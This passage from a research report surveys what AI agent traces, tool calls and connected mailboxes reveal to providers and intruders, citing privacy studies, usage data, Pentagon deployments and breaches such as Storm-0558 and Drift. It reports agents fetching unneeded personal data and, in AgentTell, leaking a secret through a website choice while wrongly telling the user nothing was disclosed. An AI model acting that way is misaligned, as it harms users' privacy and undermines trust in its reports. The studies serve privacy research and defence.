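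Raw totals in the security-testing data can mislead. A single GitHub token appeared 1,023 times in three sessions of one user. The scan initially flagged 1,174 sessions, but about one in ten of these contained only strings that looked like placeholders, which Mayoral-Vilches filtered out. A few heavy leakers can also dominate a count. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports 572 matches for API key patterns, from 101 agents, in a scan of public posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent accounted for almost a third of the scan's matches across all categories, which also included internal addresses and file paths.

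### Mailboxes and office files

None of these collections shows what an agent reads in an official's inbox. Programmers' agents mostly run commands and read or edit files. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, tools that users added through the Model Context Protocol made up only 1.4 percent of tool calls. Their sample also excludes companies' private code, and 16 percent of the sessions came from the firm that makes the logging tool. The developers in *TraceLab* were its own researchers and people around them.

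Agent logs from real inboxes are almost never public, probably for privacy reasons. In one of the coding studies, Khan and K S refused to release even their own transcripts because these contained private work and secrets. A mailbox would be harder to share, since it is full of messages from people who never agreed to take part in a study.

The argument about officials' mail therefore depends mainly on how agents work. The log of a mail task will contain other people's messages, whatever the averages for programmers turn out to be. The number of messages could be small, if an office agent answers most requests after one search, or large, if it reads hundreds of emails to prepare for a single meeting. Nobody has published figures on how many threads a typical task opens, how many outsiders' messages it includes, or how often those messages contain a password or a confidential offer.

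No one has applied the labels from the chat studies to tool results either. Personal information appears in 34.5 percent of ChatGPT messages, but an agent's log with ten times as many entries does not necessarily hold ten times as much of it. Much of what a coding agent reads is program text with nothing personal in it. In a mailbox, almost every message has a named sender and recipient, so the proportion with personal information could be far higher than in chats or code.

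Providers could answer some of these questions without publishing anyone's mail. Khan and K S ran their search locally, stored none of the secrets it matched, and released only totals. A provider that keeps traces from office agents could do the same on a much larger sample.

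## Experiments on what tool calls reveal about a user

Researchers lack logs from real offices, so they use synthetic users instead. Because they invent each user's age, religion and health, they can check what a model guesses about that user from the agent's log.

### PrivacyTrace

In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 1,000 people for a benchmark called PrivacyTrace. Each person has 17 attributes. Thirteen are descriptive: age, sex, ethnicity, citizenship, current city, birthplace, education, income, relationship status, religion, occupation, and one physical and one mental health condition, either of which can be "none". The other four are exact identifiers: name, email address, phone number and government ID number. The group roughly follows population statistics for adults in 26 countries, so about half of them come from China or India.

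A language model wrote one task for each person in each of four domains: travel, health, shopping and career learning. It saw the person's whole profile and had to request something they might plausibly want done, without including identifiers or unrelated sensitive facts. A second copy of the model played the user, and a third acted as the agent, with real tools from 25 servers for services such as flight search, web search, weather and geocoding, which turns a place name into coordinates. The 4,000 runs produced 67,950 tool calls, or about 17 per run.

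The attacker was also a language model. It received the tool calls and their results, without the conversation or the agent's reasoning, and had to guess all 17 attributes even when it had no evidence. The attack success rate is the share of guesses that were right, with failed or unreadable answers counted as wrong. The main test had 68,000 guesses, 17 for each of 4,000 traces. An age range counted as right if it contained the true age, while a guess at current location had to name the right city.

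Some guesses are right by luck. A random guess about sex is right about half the time, and "none" is a common answer for both health conditions. To measure the effect of luck, Duan and colleagues also had the model guess from the list of attributes alone, with no trace.

| What the model saw | Attack success rate | Attributes right, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| The list of attributes only | 17.97% | 3.1 |
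| One task: tool names, descriptions and call order | 14.53% | 2.5 |
| One task: the same, plus results | 24.54% | 4.2 |
| One task: the same, plus arguments but no results | 27.71% | 4.7 |
| One task: the complete trace | 26.25% | 4.5 |
| Four linked tasks, one per domain | 32.77% | 5.6 |

The model therefore got about 1.4 more attributes right per person with one complete trace than by guessing without any, and about 2.5 more with four linked traces.

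The identifiers lower these averages. The model got only 35 of 16,000 identifiers right from single traces: 34 names, one phone number, and no email addresses or government ID numbers. For the other 13 attributes, the single-trace success rate works out to about 34 percent. It was highest for citizenship (58 percent), religion (50 percent) and ethnicity (50 percent).

These three attributes are related, so a model that works out someone's country can often guess their religion too. Duan and colleagues tested this by splitting the attack into two steps. The model first named only the attributes it thought the trace supported, then filled in the rest from those answers without seeing the trace again. It scored 21.78 percent on the attributes it filled in, compared with 18.48 percent for blind guesses on the same ones.

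In the first step, the model picked about three attributes per trace that it considered supported, and it got 46 percent of them right.

More expensive attacker models did little better. Four models scored between 25.29 and 28.32 percent, and running one on all 4,000 traces cost from $46 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to $1,080 for GPT-5.5. At DeepSeek's price of about 1.2 cents per trace, profiling a million tasks would cost around $12,000.

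### Why arguments reveal the most

The model was worse at guessing about users when it saw only tool names and call order than when it saw no trace at all. The names and order seem to have drawn it away from its safest guesses without giving it anything better. This is reassuring about services that log only metadata, as Grafana's ready-made integrations with coding agents do by default, at least where the tool names are as general as "web search".

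Arguments contain what the agent asked for, such as a city, a budget, a departure time or a medical term. Results can confirm these clues, but they also add material unrelated to the user. For example, a search for flights to Lagos reveals something about the traveller, but it also returns many flights that mostly don't. This may be why the complete trace scored slightly lower than the version with arguments but no results.

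A single tool operator could learn much of this. When Duan and colleagues gave the model only the calls that one server had received, it scored 24.24 percent, compared with 17.95 percent for blind guesses and 27.33 percent for the whole task. One server's calls therefore provided about two-thirds of the gain over blind guessing. The most revealing servers included those for geocoding, flight search, web search, weather and time. Even to check the weather, an agent has to send the service the place where the user will be and the time.

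### How a provider's position differs

PrivacyTrace tests what someone could learn from tool traffic alone. The observer it tests that is most like a provider is a gateway that sees a user's complete traces and can link them. A real provider also sees the conversation, which can contain facts that no tool receives. The provider's success rate should therefore be higher, though the results with the complete trace show that extra text does not always help.

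The provider also usually has the account holder's name and email address, and often a phone number, so it already has the identifiers that the model failed to infer. Together with the five or six attributes that four linked tasks revealed, these would bring the total to about eight of 17. The account also links every task the person has run. For the transport official, that could be hundreds of traces a year, compared with the four that Duan and colleagues linked. It is unknown how quickly the gains from linking more traces would level off.

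How much tool calls reveal also depends on the tools. Those in PrivacyTrace mostly looked up public information, and none opened a private mailbox. With a mailbox connected, the results of the calls could easily reveal more than their arguments, and the provider's success rate would probably rise again.

Other features of the experiment could make its figures too high. The model that wrote the tasks knew the whole profile, so its tasks may fit the person more closely than real requests would. By default, the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the tasks, played the user, ran the agent and made the guesses. If it associates certain purchases with a certain religion, it could write that stereotype into a task and then use it to guess the religion. The other three attackers scored about as well, so the effect is not specific to DeepSeek, but language models may share many of the same stereotypes.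 In a real office, an aide may also run tasks for a minister, and the trace would then mix information about both people.

For firms and officials, the larger problem is that PrivacyTrace scores attributes such as age, education and citizenship, which are usually public for a minister. It does not score facts that a rival or a foreign government would care about more, such as which bidder the ministry prefers, how much it is prepared to pay and who is about to lose their job. In the bus example, the agent's log contains the full scoring sheet and confidential price offer, so nobody would need to infer them.

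### Agents that fetch more than they need

How much a trace reveals also depends on how much the agent reads. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents fetch personal data that a task does not require. Its 1,182 cases use synthetic records and working tools, and cover 16 fields, including healthcare, finance, government and human resources.

The researchers decided in advance which data the agent needed in each case. They counted an item as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it, and every task could be completed with only the necessary data. In one case, the agent needs two blood test results. It can request just those fields or the whole patient record, which also contains a national ID number and a home address. In another, the user asks for a scholarship report in a Word file, but a spreadsheet with the same name also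 contains details of psychiatric treatment.

All ten agents in the test fetched data outside the limit, though at very different rates. Five of them show the range.

| Agent's model | Tasks completed | Cases with unneeded personal data | The same, with a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 7% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 29% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 21% | 12% |
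| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 48% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 52% | Not tested |

Agents that completed more tasks also tended to fetch more unneeded data, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across the ten agents. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and fetched unneeded data less than half as often, so a capable agent does not have to fetch so much. An instruction to respect privacy reduced unneeded fetching in every agent that received it, but always by less than half. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

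The rates do not apply to everyday work, because Zhang, Han and colleagues put something sensitive within reach in every case. They also counted material as unnecessary if it only confirmed a fact or added context, a standard by which a careful human assistant preparing for a meeting would also overreach.

After each task, the researchers took away the agent's tools and asked it a question aimed at the sensitive item. In 18.5 percent of the cases where GPT-5.1 had fetched unneeded data, neither its original answer nor its reply to this question disclosed the target information. In those cases, the whole chat would give a user no sign that the agent had seen the data, but the trace would contain the data.

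### What agents pass on to their tools

Agents also send out more personal information than they need to. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gave three models 20 everyday requests that contained personal information. With ordinary instructions, between 81 and 88 percent of the tool calls included at least one unnecessary sensitive detail. When asked about the weather for a medical visit, a model sent the weather service the street address and mentioned the user's cardiology appointment, although the service needed only the city name. All three models titled a calendar entry "Couples Counseling" followed by the therapist's name.

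When Li and Xu told the models to send as little personal data as possible, and showed them how, the share of such calls fell to 36 percent for GPT-4o and 50 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell only from 81 to 76 percent. The experiment used only 120 requests and models that are now old, and every task contained something the models could leak. It still helps explain why tool-call arguments were so revealing in PrivacyTrace, because agents tend to copy the user's circumstances into them.

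This kind of oversharing gives new information to the tool operator but not to the provider, which already had the conversation the model copied the details from. Li and Xu's remedy is a program that removes or blurs unnecessary details before a call reaches the tool. On 307 calls from three models, it cut their measure of privacy cost by 81 to 92 percent. In a separate test with mock services, 16 of 20 tasks still worked as intended, and the other four failed because the program had deleted an address that a map service needed. The program doesn't protect users from the provider, because it edits each call only after the provider's model has written it. Li and Xu leave malicious providers out of their threat model.

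An operator who can see the arguments of tool calls can often work out what the user asked. In *IntentMiner*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models reconstruct requests from the tools' descriptions, arguments and results. Other models judged that about 86 percent of the best model's reconstructions matched the original request. When the researchers withheld the arguments, the models recovered 18 to 20 percent fewer of the names and places in the request.

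Reconstructing a request from tool calls is much easier than profiling a person, because the agent often copies the user's words into the calls' arguments. Few of the requests were sensitive. A typical one asked for a list of upcoming events about Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

An agent's choices on a website can reveal a private fact about its user even if the agent never states it. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents that learned something private on one website and then carried out a task on another. The user had told them not to disclose personal details to any website. In one task, agents looked up the user's role in a trade union and then registered the user for a community event. The event site offered registration through several organisations, including the union, or without any. Agents that had read about the union registered through it in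 90.3 percent of sessions, so the site's owner could learn of the membership from an ordinary access log.

Across 20 kinds of secrets and 9,760 sessions, agents that knew a secret revealed it through the option they picked 61.1 percent of the time. Shahriar and colleagues also ran comparison sessions in which the agent had learned nothing beforehand, because an agent might pick the revealing option by default. In 34.5 percent of the sessions with a leak, the agent wrongly told the user it had disclosed nothing. In those sessions, the chat log would be misleading, but the trace would show which option the agent clicked.

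### Inference from network traffic alone

Encryption normally hides an agent's prompts, arguments and results from an internet provider or office firewall, but either can usually see which websites a computer contacts, when, and how much data passes. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines how much someone could learn from this information when an agent researches a question by searching and reading the web from the user's own machine. People may choose this kind of agent to keep their questions private, but it contacts about 70 to 140 different domains for a single question.

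GPT-4o tried to reconstruct the question from the list of domains and five worked examples. Jeong and colleagues say the attack recovered over 73 percent of the functional and domain knowledge in the prompts. That figure comes from similarity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, that another model assigned to reconstructions of 20 test questions, so it does not mean that the attack recovered 73 percent of the prompts. The reconstructions scored 0.77 for having the same goal and 0.74 for needing the same kind of source, but only 0.52 for naming the same subject. An observer would often learn that someone was comparing medical treatments, for example, but would less often learn which ones.

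The same team tested personal traits on synthetic people with 32 traits each, whose agents ran 21 to 35 queries over a simulated week. After three sessions, the attack typically inferred 6 to 10 traits with a similarity score above 0.7. After seven sessions, it usually inferred 12 to 14, and 19 for the most exposed person. Some traits were easy to guess, such as veteran status, which scored 0.90, because most people are not veterans. The researchers had also written five of each person's traits into that person's queries, and these were generally easier to recover than the rest.

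This result is consistent with PrivacyTrace, where tool names and call order were useless, because a domain name often gives the same kind of information as a tool call's arguments. A call to a tool named "web search" could concern anything, but a visit to a fertility clinic's website suggests a particular subject. Full page addresses are more specific still. When the attacker could see them instead of domains, the overall similarity between its reconstruction and the original question, as rated by a model, rose from 0.42 to 0.60. A provider that runs the browsing itself could see both the full addresses and the pages.

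Many of these visits were unnecessary. When Jeong and colleagues limited the agent to a tenth of its domains, the quality of its reports hardly changed (8.54, down from 8.55), but the similarity score for the reconstructed questions fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Like the agents in PrivacyPeek, a research agent would reveal less if it didn't read as much.

Encrypted traffic between a user and an online agent can help reveal the user's occupation, even when all of it goes to one company. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded the sizes and timing of encrypted packets, which vary with what an agent does. Image generation, for example, produces a pause and then a large burst. About 87 percent of the time, their system correctly identified which of 50 specialised agents someone was using. Because people in different occupations use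 different agents, the researchers then guessed each user's occupation from 12 broad categories. The right category was among the top three guesses for 73.9 percent of simulated users in occupations with high exposure to language models, and for 69.1 percent of 49 real participants, based on the agents they preferred. If the categories were equally common, three random picks would include the right one 25 percent of the time.

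### The missing comparison

None of these experiments measures how much more a provider learns from an agent's trace than from a chat log. PrivacyTrace hides the conversation from the attacker, and the studies of chats include no tool calls.

Comparing results from the two kinds of study does not solve the problem. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 conversations between a synthetic user and a chatbot. From a single conversation, a model's first guesses were correct for an average of 6.9 of the user's 21 attributes, or 33 percent. That is almost the same as the 32.77 percent that Duan and colleagues got from four linked traces.

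But the people, attributes, scoring and topics were all different. The users in Wang and colleagues' study had come to talk about their mental health, and nine of the 21 attributes concerned health or emotional support. An average conversation exposed about half of those nine, but only 22 percent of the demographic and economic attributes. If the users had been asking about flights, the chats would presumably have revealed far less about their health.

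A proper comparison would use the same users and the same tasks, and give the attacker three versions of each record:

1. **Chat alone:** the user's messages and the agent's replies.
2. **Trace alone:** the tool calls, with their arguments and results.
3. **Both together,** which is closest to what a provider has.

The same model would guess the same attributes with each set of records, and once with no records to measure how often it is right by luck. The agent's trace would add the difference between the success rate with both the chat and the trace and the rate with the chat alone. This difference could be small even if the trace alone were very revealing, because the chat might already contain the same facts.

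A first version could reuse the PrivacyTrace runs, which already include a conversation between the user and the agent that Duan and colleagues left out of the attack. Rerunning the attack on all 4,000 records would cost about $50 at their lowest price, or somewhat more with the conversations added. The result would apply only to tools that look up public information, and to simulated users who knew their own profiles and may have talked about themselves more or less than real people do.

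To learn about firms and officials, researchers would have to connect the agent to a mailbox and document store, and replace the personal attributes with questions about the organisation, such as which bidder is ahead, what the budget limit is and who opposes the deal. Real mailboxes would give the most convincing answer, but they are so hard to share that the first experiment of this kind would probably have to use an invented organisation with invented mail.

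## How far firms and governments have connected agents to their records

How much a provider could learn about firms and officials depends partly on how many of them have connected an agent to their mail, files and accounts. Most of the large usage studies come from providers and measure users and requests, but not the number of connected mailboxes.

### What people ask agents to do

Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. They randomly sampled 100,000 people who had used the agent between July 9 and October 22, 2025, and had a model sort all of these users' agent requests by purpose. They counted a request only if the agent controlled the browser or acted in an outside application, such as a mail or calendar program, which excluded plain web searches.

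Editing documents and forms made up 8 percent of requests. Account management, which includes logging in, changing settings and summarising account information, made up 7 percent. Email ranked just below social media, which had 7 percent. Together, documents, accounts and email made up between 15 and 22 percent. The two largest uses were help with courses (13 percent) and shopping for goods (9 percent).

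The study probably misses some of the tasks that would reveal the most about an office, because Yang and colleagues left out the rare requests that triggered more than one call to a browser or outside application. The bus briefing, in which the agent went from a calendar to a mailbox to a finance system, might have been one of those requests.

Five of the study's six authors work for Perplexity, which is a conflict of interest. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, raised the same concern about a 2026 follow-up that compared two of the company's products. The conflict matters less for the 2025 figures, because Perplexity has little to gain from exaggerating how many people use its agent for homework.

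OpenAI's data are more recent and include business customers. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used automated classifiers to label what people asked Codex to do, without reading the messages. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Among people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, 17.3 percent of those on business plans had used Codex, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those on personal plans.

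Most Codex requests concerned software, but people also used it to write documents, analyse spreadsheets and coordinate communication. Johnston and colleagues classify requests by the result the user wanted, whatever tools the agent used, and give no figure for mail. They would probably count the bus briefing as one written document, although the agent read nine mail threads to produce it.

Ordinary chats can also involve tools. In the week before June 11, 60.3 percent of Codex turns and 21.9 percent of ChatGPT turns included at least one tool call. Many more people use ChatGPT than Codex, so a large part of the tool output that reaches OpenAI may come from what users think of as chats.

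Data from other companies also show that programming dominates. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites an Anthropic analysis that found most agent activity was in software engineering, with early use in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. It also reports that programming accounted for 58 percent of tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models.

### Use inside firms

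A few heavy users account for much of the agent use in firms. Johnston and colleagues studied legal staff at companies where they knew most people's job titles. Codex produced 1.9 percent of the average legal user's combined output from Codex and ChatGPT, but 17.6 percent of the total for all legal users. A few of these staff used Codex heavily, so OpenAI would have received a great deal of agent data from them and very little from most of their colleagues.

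Use rose at every level of seniority. Executives and managers devoted a larger share of their Codex output to written documents than other staff did. Their files are also the most likely to cover budgets, dismissals and deals.

An office that hardly uses agents can start using them heavily within months. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20 percent of their output, and a month later about 75 percent. OpenAI trained its employees and set no limits on their use, so other firms will probably move more slowly. But the data end in June 2026, before OpenAI released ChatGPT Work and dots, which are designed for more than programming.

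Some firms build agents instead of buying them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 69 agents already in use. Of these, 44 percent were used in finance and banking and 42 percent in corporate services, with some counted in more than one field. About half served the organisation's own employees and 40 percent outside customers. Because the survey covered only agents already in use, these figures do not measure what proportion of banks has one.

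None of these studies counts the firms that have linked an agent to their mail system or document store, or records what permissions they gave it. The closest measure is the use of skills in Codex, some of which include connections to outside services such as Google Drive. In one week in June, 30.4 percent of active Codex users on business plans used at least one skill. That figure includes skills for generating images or handling PDFs, so the share who had connected a document store could be much lower.

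The studies do not measure how often employees connect agents without permission either, but the Comet data indicate that many people used personal accounts for work. Yang and colleagues excluded all enterprise accounts, and their classifier still labelled 30 percent of the remaining agent requests as professional. Some of these people were presumably self-employed, and others may have had their employer's approval.

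Yang and colleagues also excluded anyone who had opted out of letting Perplexity keep their data for training. The work requests in their sample therefore came from accounts that allowed this, but an employer would probably have opted out for its own files.

### The Pentagon's platform

In December 2025 the US Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of Trump's second term, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026).

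The official count of users has risen quickly. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) dates to May 1, 2026, reported over 1.3 million. The department's AI office, CDAO (2026), reported over 1.6 million in late June. On September 22, a senior official said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day.

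Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number from another official. A platform cannot have more users in one week than it has had in total, so at least one of these figures was wrong or out of date. The 1.7 million figure was probably the outdated one, since Fortune (2026) had already reported it at the start of September.

The number of agents is harder to interpret. Harper cites an official who said earlier in the year that staff had created 100,000, while the May announcement refers to hundreds of thousands. Staff can build these agents without writing code. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the agents can carry out multi-step tasks, take in various data sources and be shared with a team. A comptroller, for example, could build one to analyse financial data. But the same tool also produces what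 the department calls custom AI assistants, some of which may be little more than saved instructions with a few files attached.

Using GenAI.mil does not necessarily mean connecting a mailbox. ChatGPT joined the platform at the end of August, along with xAI's Grok. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT's main features there at launch were chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, with others to follow. Someone who uploads a contract to ChatGPT on the platform creates roughly the same record as any chatbot user who attaches a file.

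The material can still be sensitive. The War Department says every tool on GenAI.mil is certified for Impact Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest authorisation for systems that hold non-public, unclassified data. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo that urges agencies to treat AI models as potential insiders, notes that the authorisation also covers agents that staff create. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) suggests uses that include drafting and reviewing procurement and contracting materials, the work the transport official does in the bus example.

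The department is also putting models on its classified networks. The May announcement named eight companies that will provide technology there: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In September an official said the most advanced models would reach the secret and top-secret networks, as well as special access programs, which have tighter restrictions.

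Anthropic is missing from the list because of a dispute over how the military could use its models. The company wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In August a federal judge called the designation and related actions "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reports. The Pentagon publicly objected that Anthropic might interfere with military operations. The litigation also produced some evidence on a separate question, whether the company could learn secrets from the military's prompts.

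### Whether the text reaches the developer

A government with enough money and bargaining power can have the model run in a separate cloud or on its own systems. The developer may then see much less than it would under an ordinary subscription, but this varies by contract.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT on GenAI.mil runs in an authorised government cloud, that the data stay isolated in the government environment, and that the company does not use them to train its public or commercial models. If the isolation works, these conversations stay off the servers that handle OpenAI's other customers. OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether any of its employees can open logs in the government environment. Its promise about training also does not rule out using the data to train models made specifically for the government. Apollo Research mentions reports that someone has used department data for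 fine-tuning (training an existing model further).

OpenAI has a larger role on the classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment with safety software that OpenAI operates. The company can run and update classifiers, which are programs that check whether a use breaks the agreed limits. Some of its security-cleared employees also work with the department. OpenAI presents this arrangement as a way to verify independently that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

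To check requests in this way, the classifiers have to process at least some of what users send or the model produces. OpenAI does not say whether any of that text leaves the classified network, how long its software keeps it, or what the cleared employees can read. A developer that can do more to enforce limits on its model's use usually has to see more of that use.

According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them, and no technical means to control them or shut them down. The company had a reason to emphasise this, since the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. But S&P Global reports that the government's lawyer, who had reason to contradict the company, did not dispute at a hearing that it could not alter how Claude functions after deployment. He argued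 instead that Anthropic might manipulate future software updates.

If Anthropic's account is right, someone who took over the company would not have received the Pentagon's prompts or Claude's replies through that deployment. They might have gained access through a malicious update, but only if the government installed it.

A model may run on a cloud operated by a company other than its developer. Microsoft (2025) announced that its Azure OpenAI service, which hosts OpenAI's models, had authorisation for data at every US government classification level. When an agency uses a model through this service, anyone asking who could read its logs has to consider Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

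The contracts might answer some of these questions, but the public cannot read them in full. The Intercept (2026) sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages about the military's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. Certification for Gemini and Grok on GenAI.mil indicates that their environment meets a security standard, but not which of each developer's employees, if any, can see what users type.

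Few public bodies can negotiate like the Pentagon. A city transport office, a small ministry or a member of parliament's staff may buy a standard business plan, and the provider would process their text on the same terms as a private company's.

### People who never used the product

User counts leave out the people who email users. A provider can reach an email conversation if any participant has connected their mailbox to its agent, even if the others never use AI.

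Suppose that one person in ten has connected a mailbox to the same provider, and that these users are spread at random. The chance that at least one of the *k* participants in a conversation has connected is then 1 − 0.9^*k*. If each agent has so far read one in five of the conversations in its user's mailbox, the chance that an agent has already read a given conversation is 1 − 0.98^*k*.

| People in the conversation | Provider has a connection that reaches it | An agent has already read it |
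|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 4% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |

The middle column corresponds to live access and the right-hand column to traces, if the provider keeps them. Avoiding agents gives only partial protection. When someone who has never connected a mailbox is in a conversation with four other people, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one of them has connected theirs.

Both starting figures are invented, and users are not spread at random. Colleagues often use the same product because their employer bought it. When users cluster like this, the same number of them reaches fewer conversations overall, because many of their messages go to other connected users. But if a whole firm connects its mail system, the provider can reach every email conversation that outsiders have with that firm.

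### One provider for rival firms

One provider can serve competing firms, their lawyers and the authorities that oversee them. Each customer shares its documents on the understanding that the other customers will not see them. Bidders for the bus contract normally don't know what their rivals have offered, but if all three use the same provider, the provider may have access to every offer.

The likelihood of this depends on the provider's market share. Suppose each of the three bidders and its outside law firm hold copies of the bidder's confidential offer, and the city holds all three offers. Each organisation independently picks one provider and connects its document store to that provider's agent. The table shows the chance that a given provider could reach at least two of the three offers.

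| Organisations that connect an agent | Provider has 20% of the market | Provider has 40% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| The bidders | 10% | 35% |
| The bidders and their law firms | 30% | 70% |
| The bidders, their law firms and the city | 44% | 82% |

Law firms make such a difference because they hold a second copy of each offer. With a 40 percent share, the provider misses an offer only if neither the bidder nor its law firm is a customer, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. It can therefore reach each offer with a probability of 64 percent, up from 40 percent. A regulator that reviewed the award would hold a third copy.

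Doubling the provider's market share more than triples the chance in the first row, because two bidders must be its customers at the same time. The gain from overlapping customers therefore grows faster than the provider's market share.

These assumptions can understate or overstate a provider's reach. Many organisations use several providers, as the Pentagon does on GenAI.mil, so each provider covers more of the market. But a law firm may forbid agents in client folders, or an employee's permissions may not include the offer. The table also measures what an agent could reach through a connection, and the agent may never have opened the document.

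If the city ran its model on its own systems, as some governments do, the provider could no longer reach the offers through the city's files. The bidders and their law firms would still have copies, so with a 40 percent market share, the provider's chance of reaching at least two offers would fall only from 82 to 70 percent.

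## Cases in which mailboxes, agent connections and provider logs were opened

Break-ins and investigations are better evidence of how people use access to records than the access itself, since a provider that could read two rival bids may never look at either. They can show whose records people open, how much they take and what they search for. Intruders have copied officials' mail from a cloud host and used the access tokens of an AI sales agent, and AI companies have read their own users' logs and published what they learned. None of the cases here involves an intruder stealing stored traces from a company that runs AI models.

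### US officials' mail in Microsoft's cloud

In May and June 2023 a hacking group copied mail from Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and several sources tied it to the Chinese government. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts that studied major cyber incidents, described the theft in detail in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims.

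The group held a Microsoft signing key, a secret that the login system uses to confirm who a user is. A flaw in the system made the key far more powerful than Microsoft had intended, so the group could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox, with live access much like Microsoft's own.

The group's choice of mailboxes is therefore informative. It opened the mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China; Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia; and Congressman Don Bacon. According to the Board, these officials had substantial responsibility for US relations with China. The group may have limited itself to a few hundred accounts to avoid notice, but that would not explain why it picked these accounts.

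It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department eventually identified 13 compromised accounts, an average of about 4,600 emails each if the list is complete. The first six included accounts of staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

The aides who prepare a trip collect the briefing papers and argue over the agenda, so their mail may reveal more about the trip than the Secretary's own. If one of them had used an agent to prepare it, as the transport official did for a meeting, the agent's trace would have contained many of the relevant threads in one place. The thieves had to find those threads among thousands of emails. They could read some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks.

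At one minute per email, a person would need about 25 working weeks to read the 60,000 emails. Duan and colleagues paid about 1.2 cents to have DeepSeek's model profile a user from one trace. At that price per email, having a model read the whole collection would cost $720. The cost of reading no longer forces a thief to be selective, though each extra mailbox still raises the risk of detection.

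Microsoft disabled the key in late June. Almost immediately, the group tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing, which suggests that it still wanted the incoming email. The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The Board also noted a separate break-in, disclosed in January 2024, in which another state's hackers reached Microsoft's corporate email and source code.

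Microsoft held the mail stolen in 2023 because it hosted the mailboxes, and the theft involved no AI agent. A few mail hosts could therefore already read a great deal of official correspondence before anyone connected an agent to it. When an official links a Microsoft mailbox to another company's agent, someone could also open the mailbox through that company. If such break-ins were equally likely at the two companies and independent of each other, the link would nearly double the risk to the mailbox. The increase is probably smaller for officials who use an assistant from the company that already hosts their mail.

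### Access tokens from a sales agent

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Firms can link it to their customer records in Salesforce with access tokens. Between August 8 and at least August 18, 2025, thieves stole these tokens and used them to export large volumes of data from many firms' Salesforce accounts, according to the Google Threat Intelligence Group.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* also reports that the theft affected hundreds of Salesforce customers. These firms had presumably each decided separately to link Drift to their records, but a single theft of tokens exposed them all.

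The thieves did not need the agent's logs, because the tokens gave them live access to the records themselves.

They also seem to have wanted the passwords in the customers' records more than information about the customers themselves. ITPro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data* reports that Google judged the main aim to be harvesting credentials, and that the thieves searched the data after exporting it. Paganini (2025), in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*, reports that they were looking for keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data. Such secrets probably end up in sales and support records because someone types them into a note or a request for help.

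Khan and K S ran a similar search, for harmless reasons, on one Intel developer's agent transcripts and found five tokens. The Drift theft shows that criminals run such searches on stolen business text on a large scale. It also shows how access can spread, since a token opened a firm's customer records, and a key in those records could open the firm's cloud storage, which Drift had no connection to.

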